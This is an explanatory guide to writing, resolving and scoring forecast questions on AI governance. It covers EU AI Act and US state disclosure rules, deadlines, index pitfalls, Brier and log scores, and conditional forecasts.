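The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission and its AI Office oversight of general-purpose AI models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the amended Act, requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The article sets no date for the first list, and it lets the Commission protect trade secrets. If a model isn't on a public list by a forecast's deadline, the Commission may have decided that it doesn't qualify, or may not have published yet.

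Less of the companies' own reporting is public. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, but those reports go to the authorities. The Act requires a published assessment of whether its voluntary codes of practice are adequate. Forecasters could use that assessment to settle a question about the codes, but not one about a particular company.

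The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, changed some of the Act's dates. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

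With six days to go, a question about whether regulators would issue the first fine under the high-risk rules by the end of 2026 became almost certain to resolve No. Forecasters who had expected strict enforcement would have scored poorly because the timetable changed. People who write questions about whether regulators will enforce a rule should state how the question resolves if lawmakers postpone the rule.

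The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, is the best source for resolving forecasts about any of these dates.

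### What companies publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Forecasters can then compare the new version with the old one. However, the company first decides whether a change is material, and the law doesn't require it to keep old versions online. Saving a copy of the framework in a public archive on the day a forecast question is written ensures that the old version is available for comparison.

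Developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and limits in a model card or system card, which can also serve as the report that the state laws require. For large developers, the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. The report shows what the company told the public about its tests, but not whether it ran them well or reported every worrying result. All three laws also allow redactions for reasons such as security and trade secrets.

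A missing report is hard to interpret. SB 53 requires a report when a company lets a third party use a new frontier model. Even a release to a few business customers would normally count, but internal use and access mainly for evaluation don't, so a developer could run a powerful new model internally for months without publishing anything about it. Some developers also publish broader risk reports that cover several models, but the three laws don't require a separate document of that kind, and a company that published one last year might not do so again.

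Securities filings are more regular. Companies listed on US stock exchanges report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, and the largest have 60 days after the end of their financial year to file an annual report. They must also disclose certain major events within four business days. The filings are good evidence of important lawsuits and of revenue, including whether a company has passed the $500 million threshold in the state laws. But they are poor evidence of safety practice, because lawyers can fill the risk section with general warnings. Private companies don't have to file anything comparable.

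Lists of signatories show who has made a promise, but forecast questions about them still need careful wording. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The question "Will xAI sign the code?" would therefore have had no clear answer, unlike a question about that chapter.

### Why "published" is easier to settle than "followed"

A resolver can check whether a company has published a safety framework by visiting its website. Checking whether the company followed the framework requires knowing which tests staff ran, what they found and whether managers made exceptions. If the framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, even an employee with full access might not be able to tell whether the company complied.

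SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and bans materially false statements about compliance. A company's claim to have complied is therefore slightly better evidence than ordinary publicity. But the ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the attorney general can sue.

The question writer can instead use an *indicator*, a publicly observable event or fact that is evidence of something harder to see. For example, a lawsuit by the attorney general accusing a company of breaking its framework would be substantial evidence that something had gone wrong. A year without a lawsuit would be much weaker evidence that the company had complied, since officials might not know about a breach or might settle for a private warning. A 5% chance of a lawsuit therefore doesn't imply a 95% chance of compliance.

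Illinois's audits should provide better evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from companies' own reporting to independent verification. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and model reports, and describe any material deviations. Outsiders could settle a question such as "Will an auditor report a material deviation by Company X?"

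The company will still choose and pay its auditor, although it can't tie the payment to the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The company also redacts the report before publishing it. A clean audit would be stronger evidence than the company's own claim, but people could still disagree about what "substantially" means.

### Setting a deadline around a publication date

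Many governance questions need two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. Suppose a forecaster asks whether a large developer will materially change its safety framework during 2026. A company that makes a change on 20 December has until 19 January to publish it. If the question is resolved on 1 January, it could resolve as No even though the change happened in time and the company obeyed the law. The resolution rules should require the change to take effect by 31 December but accept evidence published by 31 January.

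Forecasts about the Illinois audits need a later deadline. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and publish the redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so a developer could hire one in December 2028, receive the report in March 2029 and publish it in April. The question "Will any company publish an Illinois audit by the end of 2028?" would therefore mainly test how fast companies and auditors work. A deadline of 30 June 2029 would test more directly whether the audits happen.

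When a forecast depends on a scheduled official report, its deadline should allow for late publication. California's first incident summary is due on New Year's Day, a public holiday, and there is no record of how punctually the office publishes this report. A question about the summary's contents might allow until the end of June, and its rules should specify what happens if no summary has appeared by then. Whether the summary will be late should be a separate question.

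The Commission sometimes announces a fine in a press release months before it publishes a redacted version of the decision. If a question can resolve only on the published decision, it may stay open long after the answer is public. It is better to accept the press release as evidence of the fine and its amount, and to require the decision only for questions about the Commission's reasoning.

### Indices that grade companies

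An index can settle a question that would otherwise require the resolver to read hundreds of pages. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades from a panel of outside experts, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose. Forecasters could predict whether any company will get a B or better in the next AI Safety Index. The answer would be clear, but it would depend on who sits on the panel and how strictly they grade.

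The bigger danger is that an index changes its method before the deadline. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers concluded that companies had become less open, but they had also added new criteria and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. A 2024 forecast that the average would fall would have been correct, but the changes in method may have caused the fall.

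Indices that count laws have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that its figures for national AI laws may differ from the previous year's because its method changed. It counts 25 AI-related laws passed by the United States from 2016 to 2025, whereas Steptoe's selective tracker of federal legislation listed one. The report's count of state laws, 150 in 2025, includes only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a state could regulate "automated decision systems" without adding to the total. The report also counts 58 federal AI regulations in 2025, but 28 of them came from the Executive Office of the President, so readers who take "regulations" to mean agency rules would be misled.

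Anyone writing a question that relies on an index should name the edition and save a copy of the method. They should also state whether a change in method voids the question or the resolver will recalculate the score under the old rules. Recalculation is possible only if the index's publisher releases the underlying data. It is often simpler to ask directly about one item that the index grades, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy.

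### Eight observables and how long they take

The delays in this table are typical or legal limits, and a question should allow some extra time beyond them.

| Observable | Source | Usual delay | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress.gov | Days after it becomes law | Will a federal law requiring audits of frontier models be enacted by 31 December 2027? |
| Agency rule or executive order | Federal Register | Days for an order, sometimes weeks for a rule | Will the Commerce Department publish a final rule on frontier AI incident reporting by 31 December 2027? |
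| State enforcement lawsuit | Court docket or attorney general's announcement | Same day to several days | Will California's attorney general sue a company under SB 53 by 31 December 2027? |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | European Commission website | No date set for the first list | Will a public list name at least five models on 30 June 2027? |
| Change to a safety framework | Company website | Up to 30 days under SB 53 | Will Google publish a materially changed framework by 30 June 2027? |
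| Report on a new model | System card on the company's website | None; due by release | Will the report on Anthropic's first new frontier model of 2027 name an outside evaluator? |
| Summary of safety incidents | California's report tracker | Up to a year or more after an incident | Will the tracker link to the first summary by 31 March 2027? |
| Independent audit | Company website | 30 days after the company receives it | Will any Illinois audit published by 30 June 2029 describe a material deviation? |

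## Scoring forecasts and judging a record

Once a resolver has decided a question's outcome, anyone can score the forecasts on it. A score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. The choice of formula matters because, under some formulas, forecasters get better scores by misstating what they believe.

The most obvious formula gives forecasters the probability they put on the actual outcome, so someone who said 80% earns 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show that this formula rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so earns 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% earns 0.80. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

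### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Both of the scores in common use are proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened:

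Log score = ln(*p*) for Yes, ln(1 − *p*) for No

The best possible log score is 0, and all others are negative. Some writers drop the minus sign, which makes lower scores better, so it's worth checking which convention a source uses before comparing figures.

Suppose a forecaster believes a bill has a 70% chance of passing. If they forecast 70%, they should expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The table shows the expected scores for this forecast and two others.

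| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |

The same holds for any belief *q*. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *p* equals *q*. The expected log score is *q* ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* equals *q*.

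The two scores differ most on extreme forecasts. Someone who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. If they are wrong, the same change worsens their Brier score by 0.018. Metaculus uses log scores partly because it wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and many AI governance questions concern such events. But a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, so the site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

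### A federal AI bill at 65%, then 1%

A score can depend heavily on when the forecast was made. On the Metaculus question of whether the US would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, the forecast was 65% in January 2025, with a displayed range of 49% to 90%. By 15 October it had fallen to 1%, according to the list of related questions beside RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023).

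| Date in 2025 | Forecast | Forecasters | Brier score if No | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 65% | 25 | 0.4225 | −1.05 |
| 9 September | 5% | 126 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 15 October | 1% | 162 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's similar question closed at 1% and resolved No, so its final forecast also scored 0.0001. The table's scoring of Metaculus's question is correct only if that question also resolved No. The main reason for doubt is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which a resolver with looser criteria than RAND's might have counted. But Metaculus's forecasters were at 1% in October, five months after Trump signed the Act, so they evidently didn't expect it to count. If it had counted, that forecast would have scored 0.98.

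Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast left standing for a month counts about thirty times as much as one left for a day. The three readings in the table allow a rough estimate of the crowd's average Brier score from 26 January to the end of the year. If the crowd's forecast fell in a straight line from January to September, the average was about 0.10. If it stayed at 65% until just before the September reading, the average was about 0.28, slightly worse than forecasting 50% all year. Quoting only the final score of 0.0001 would hide nearly all of the error. A fair comparison between two forecasters uses either their average scores over the same period or the scores of their forecasts at the same moment, which Metaculus calls spot scores.

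Averaging needs a correction for questions that can resolve early. A question about whether a bill will become law can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. If the average covered only the days before resolution, the opening weeks would make up a large share of it after an early Yes and a small share after a No. Forecasters could exploit that by starting with probabilities that are too high and lowering them later. Metaculus prevents this by giving everyone a zero for each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. RyanBeck and colleagues' question about the EU AI Act opened in October 2023, was due to close at the end of 2025 and resolved Yes in July 2024, about a third of the way through. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, where 50% earns 0 and certainty earns 100, a forecaster who said 99% from the first day would have averaged only about 33.

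### Why a good score may show little skill

Most bills fail, so a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by predicting that they all will. Suppose each of a hundred AI bills has a 5% chance of passing. A forecaster who always says 0% scores 1 on the bills that pass and 0 on the rest, for an expected average of 0.05. One who always gives the correct 5% can expect 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. These scores are nearly the same, and both are much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. With only twenty bills, there is a 36% chance that none will pass and that the forecaster who says 0% will have a perfect record.

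The log score separates these two forecasters better. If the first says 0.1%, the lowest that Metaculus allows, their expected average score is −0.35, compared with −0.20 for the second, who says 5%. But the second forecaster's advantage appears only once a bill has passed.

Hit rates have the same weakness. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) points out that getting 85% of questions right means nothing until you know how hard they were, since anyone can predict that the sun will rise. General forecasting questions also usually resolve No. Of the 1,499 that Bosse and colleagues generated, 29% resolved Yes.

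### Comparing a score with the base rate and with other people

A fairer test is how much a forecaster improves on someone who knows only the base rate. The usual measure is the *skill score*:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ base-rate forecast's Brier score)

Suppose ten of the hundred bills have strong backing and a 41% chance each, and the other ninety have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart and gives these probabilities can expect a Brier score of 0.033, against 0.0475 for saying 5% every time. That is a skill score of about 30%.

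On Bosse and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Of those questions, 29% resolved Yes, and forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.207. The models' skill scores against that baseline were therefore roughly 35%, 28% and 13%. This is a slightly harsh test, because nobody could have known the exact percentage in advance.

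AI legislation has so few precedents that forecasters may not agree on a base rate, and it's often easier to compare them with each other. Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. For two people, it comes to

100 × ln(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. In January 2025, a forecaster at the bottom of the displayed range for the federal bill gave No a 51% chance, and one at the top gave it 10%. If the question resolved No, the first beat the second by 163 points. Since everyone faces the same question, a hard one doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. But a Peer score depends on the competition, and a good one is easy to earn against a handful of inattentive rivals.

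A market price can be a harder baseline to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for outstanding accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and for these it showed entrants the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. The test was a little unfair to the entrants, because the benchmark compares their entries with the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news than the price they saw. About half of these questions also had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for anyone to show skill.

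### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose two people forecast a series of independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving Yes. One says 70% every time and the other says 60%. When the answer is Yes, the first has the better Brier score by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it is No, the first has the worse score by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, but its standard deviation, the typical size of the swings caused by luck, is about 0.092. In an average over *n* questions, luck shrinks with the square root of *n*. The expected advantage therefore reaches the usual 5% significance level when

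0.01 = 1.96 × 0.092 ÷ √*n*

which gives an *n* of roughly 320. Even with that many, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of passing the test, because the actual advantage falls short of the expected one about half the time. An 80% chance of passing takes about 660 questions. After fifty questions, the forecaster who says 60% is still ahead 22% of the time.

Checking a single forecaster takes fewer questions than comparing the two. A ten-point error starts to show after about a hundred questions, but the forecaster who says 70% scores better than the other only if more than 65% of the answers are Yes, and that threshold is just five points below the true rate.

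*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a Metaculus Journal article, found much the same by simulation. It compared a perfect forecaster, who knew every true probability, with others who made random errors. A forecaster whose errors averaged 6.5 percentage points still beat the perfect one in 24% of fifty-question tournaments. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, however, says that about a hundred questions can pick out reliably good forecasters, which is plausible if forecasters differ widely in skill.

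All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, which is rare in AI governance because one statute or election can shift dozens of forecasts at once. Metaculus' forecast that the US would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 2029 fell from 35% to 25% between 9 September and 15 October 2025, while the forecast for the federal bill was falling to 1%. Both outcomes depended on Congress and the White House, as did Good Judgment Open's question about a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025).

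Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between questions, 320 questions provide less evidence than ten independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can't change that.

Metaculus gives less weight to tournament questions that it considers highly correlated. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, its tournament series for AI forecasters, removing the weights left the same ten programs at the top and only swapped eighth and tenth place, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. But that tournament's questions covered subjects as varied as petrol prices and Tesla's deliveries. Correlation would be a much bigger problem in a record made up entirely of forecasts about Congress and AI, and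 the best remedy is to add forecasts about other governments, courts and companies.

### Calibration tables and their limits

A calibration table groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares the number of Yes answers with the number expected. This one uses an invented record.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Expected Yes | Actual Yes | Typical variation from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
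| 5% | 40 | 2 | 1 | ±1.4 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 3 | ±2.0 |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 6 | ±1.9 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 11 | ±1.8 |

Luck could explain the results in the first three rows. In the last row, a well-calibrated forecaster would see eleven or fewer Yes answers only about 1% of the time, so this forecaster is probably too confident when they expect something to happen. But the 1% figure also assumes that the questions are independent. If five of the nine misses were state bills that legislators dropped because of the same federal statute, most of the apparent overconfidence would come from one misjudgement about Congress.

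Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the example of the hundred bills, saying 5% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it's no help to someone who wants to know which bills to prepare for. The Brier score for a set of forecasts can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − refinement

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is Yes, and refinement measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster who always says 5% has an uncertainty of 0.0475 and zero for the other terms. The forecaster who can identify the ten stronger bills has a refinement of 0.0144, which lowers the score from 0.0475 to 0.0331.

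Poor calibration is also easier to fix than ignorance of which bills have the votes to pass, because a formula can improve calibration but can't supply that knowledge. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes how Metaculus adjusted forecasts by AI programs with one standard formula, which improved their Brier scores on Yes-or-No questions by 0.016.

### How accurate forecasters have been on AI questions

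Platforms' accuracy figures usually combine AI policy with other subjects. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the platform's own 2023 analysis, covers AI questions of all kinds. The community's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, and the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records, had 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but that score is easy to beat. If 30% of the questions resolved Yes, about the usual rate on Metaculus, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21.

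Some forecasts look doubtful before any outcome is known because they conflict with other forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025) was open for one day and closed on 1 November 2025 at 15%. Around the same time, Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) listed a related question about a federal AI bill at 1%. A law requiring cybersecurity around AI models would presumably have counted as federal AI regulation, so it couldn't have been fifteen times as likely. The one-day question included forecasts by AI programs and gave every forecast equal weight, which may explain some of the gap.

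AI forecasters have almost caught up with the best humans on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals picked by Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like assigning the correct answer a probability of 61% instead of 50%. The summer result doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. In spring 2026, when the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 to an AI lead of 2.37. In the summer ranking of individuals, four professionals still finished above every program.

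ForecastBench supports the same conclusion, but its evidence about the humans is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust for differences in difficulty between question sets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already objected to this in April, and also to the superforecasters having worked under severe time pressure and without teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are fair. By Dominus's count, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026, which is very few for telling good forecasters apart.

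Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks it is close. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. In August 2026, AI programs held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and AI.

These results may not carry over to the larger questions in AI governance. FutureEval's spring questions included whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was), but all of them resolved within about five months. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it 1% and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, suspects the question is too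 different from those on which AI forecasters have proved accurate. Their scores are unlikely to show whether he is right, because if a deadline passed without a treaty, the two systems would get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0005, and a person who had said 5% would get 0.0025.

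## Conditional forecasts

Legislators often want to know what would follow from an event that may never happen, such as a federal law requiring audits of frontier AI models. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event, B, if another event, A, happens. Forecasters usually pair it with a forecast of B if A doesn't happen.

In Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the condition, A, is the "parent" question and the outcome, B, is the "child". In one early pair, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have more than 5% of the search market in March 2024. The child was whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave that fall a 56% chance if Bing passed 5% and 44% if it didn't.

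Both questions need their own resolution criteria and deadlines, and A must be settled before B can happen. Here is an invented pair:

> Condition: Will a federal statute requiring independent audits of frontier AI models become law by 31 December 2027?
>
> Outcome: Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2029, will a frontier developer announce that someone has stolen the weights of one of its models?

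The period for the outcome starts only after the condition's deadline. If the two periods overlapped, a theft in early 2027 might be the reason Congress passed the law, yet it would count as a theft "given the law". One of Metaculus's suggested pairs had this fault, because its outcome was the sale of TikTok's US business before 2024 and its condition was that the United States didn't ban the app before 2024. A sale in June could have removed the reason for a ban and so caused the condition to be met.

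"If A doesn't happen" means "if A doesn't happen by the deadline". If Congress missed the deadline and passed the audit law in February 2028, the forecast for a world without the law would still be scored, even though the law would exist for most of the two years after the deadline.

A pair also has to fit the forecaster's other beliefs, because

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

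A forecaster who gives event A a 10% chance, and event B a 60% chance if A happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, has committed to a 10.5% chance of B overall. If they gave 20% when asked about B alone, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first gives an event about a 10% chance, then thinks through a related event in this way and arrives at 13%.

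### Why "if A then B" is a different claim

In formal logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A doesn't happen. By this standard, "If Congress requires audits of frontier models, every frontier developer will leave the country" has been true so far, because Congress hasn't required any. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 10% chance, and B a 60% chance if A happens. The statement is false only if A happens and B doesn't, which has a probability of 10% × 40%, or 4%. It therefore has a 96% chance of being true, although the forecaster gives B only a 60% chance of following A. Even if B could never follow A, the statement would have a 90% chance of being true.

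If conditional forecasts counted as correct whenever their condition failed, a forecaster could build an excellent record by choosing conditions that never happen. A conditional forecast must therefore be void when its condition fails. Metaculus asks for a pair of forecasts, one if the parent question resolves yes and one if it resolves no, and scores only the one whose condition was met. Prediction markets use refunds, so a trader who pays 12 cents for a contract gets the 12 cents back if the condition fails.

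Voiding a forecast when its condition isn't met gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, as long as they can't influence the condition. It multiplies the expected score by the chance that the condition happens, so the honest probability still has the best expected score. But voiding can greatly reduce the number of scored forecasts. If each condition has a 10% chance, about one forecast in ten is scored, so a test of skill that needs a hundred scored forecasts would take about a thousand conditional ones.

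Pairing conditional forecasts can hide how few forecasts about unlikely conditions get scored. In Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, participants forecast both halves of about 60 pairs over 14 months, and one half of every pair should be scored. But when the conditions are unlikely, nearly all the scored forecasts are about what happens if nothing changes. A forecaster could therefore score well without being able to predict the effects of a major AI law.

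### Forecasts from a 2023 workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts for two days to compare policies for reducing AI risk. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one changed answer could move the median. Metaculus advised readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative.

| Condition | Outcome | Probability if the condition happens | Probability if it doesn't |
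|---|---|---|---|
| A "moderate AI catastrophe" | The US limits the computing power used in training runs by 2025 | 30% | 10% |
| Limits on computing power | More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | 68% | 51% |
| API restrictions | AI agents recursively improve themselves | 67% | 90% |
| API restrictions and export controls on models | AI agents recursively improve themselves | 60% | 90% |

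The API restrictions would stop language models from calling themselves through the interfaces that other software uses. Participants worried that agents built on these models would use these calls to rewrite their own supporting software and get better at rewriting it each time. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a certain level of ability.

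The condition in the first row is weak, though the row fits the common view that governments act only after a disaster. A disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led one head of state or senior minister from any of five major powers to express concern publicly. The definition set no minimum for deaths or damage, and participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030. Readers who imagine a deadly accident will therefore misunderstand the 30%. The United States had not limited training runs by the end of 2025, so whichever forecast applied would resolve No, but without a clearer definition, people could argue about which one applied.

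In the second row, participants expected limits on computing power to leave more companies in the race, because the limits would stop the leaders from pulling away. They still thought the benefit of slower progress would outweigh any harm from having more competitors.

Metaculus concluded from the API forecasts that making the restrictions more likely was "potentially a high impact intervention" for people who worry about self-improving agents. This treats the gap between 90% and 67% as the effect of the restrictions, but export controls might explain it instead. Workshop participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and gave both API restrictions and export controls a 5% chance, so they expected about five in seven of the worlds with API restrictions to have export controls too.

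These forecasts imply a risk of about 85% in worlds with only API restrictions. The 67% is a weighted average of the risk in those worlds, which have a probability of 2%, and in worlds with both policies, which have a probability of 5% and a risk of 60%. The 85% figure is rough because medians from different small groups don't have to be consistent with each other. But it suggests that most of the 23-point gap came from worlds with both policies, and that API restrictions alone would have reduced the risk much less.

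### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

The LEAP panel's 2026 surveys asked for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scenarios used in this line of research. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

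The table gives the median expert's forecasts from two surveys, one on risks and one that the Forecasting Research Institute published as *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
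| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its scenarios only "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. That caution is justified, because a world where AI advances very fast by 2030 probably differs in other ways too. It may have looser regulation or a fiercer race between the United States and China, and either could raise the risk at any given level of capability. The institute was less careful in its report on benefits, where it wrote in a heading that experts forecast rapid progress "would increase" life expectancy.

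The figures for 2030 also have a timing problem. Nobody can say which scenario came true until the end of that year, so a catastrophe could happen before then. One that killed a tenth of humanity in 2028 would probably change how fast AI advanced.

Someone also has to decide which scenario came true. An earlier LEAP survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the scenario's probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their best estimate of the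 panel's share is then 36%. Some respondents may have given the scenario's probability by mistake, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design, because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote can be counted. A conditional forecast that depends on such a vote also needs a rule for split results. If 40% of the panel chose moderate progress, 35% rapid and 25% slow, the resolver would need to know whether the most popular answer decides which forecasts count.

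### How a helpful law can look harmful

The biggest danger with conditional forecasts is reading the difference between the forecast of B given A and the forecast of B given not-A as the effect of A on B. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident, and Congress has a 60% chance of passing a safety law after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. An incident would also reveal that AI systems are more dangerous than people thought, so without the law, the chance of some later harm is 50% after an incident and 10% otherwise. The law cuts those chances by a fifth, to 40% and 8%.

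The table follows 10,000 imaginary histories.

| | Histories | Chance of harm | Histories with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, then law | 1,200 | 40% | 480 |
| Incident, no law | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| No incident, law | 800 | 8% | 64 |
| No incident, no law | 7,200 | 10% | 720 |

Harm occurs in 544 (27%) of the 2,000 histories where Congress passes the law and in 1,120 (14%) of the 8,000 where it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would give harm a 27% chance if the law passes and 14% if it doesn't, even though the law helps every time. The law looks harmful because incidents cause both laws and harm, and an incident came first in 60% of the histories with the law but only 10% of those without it.

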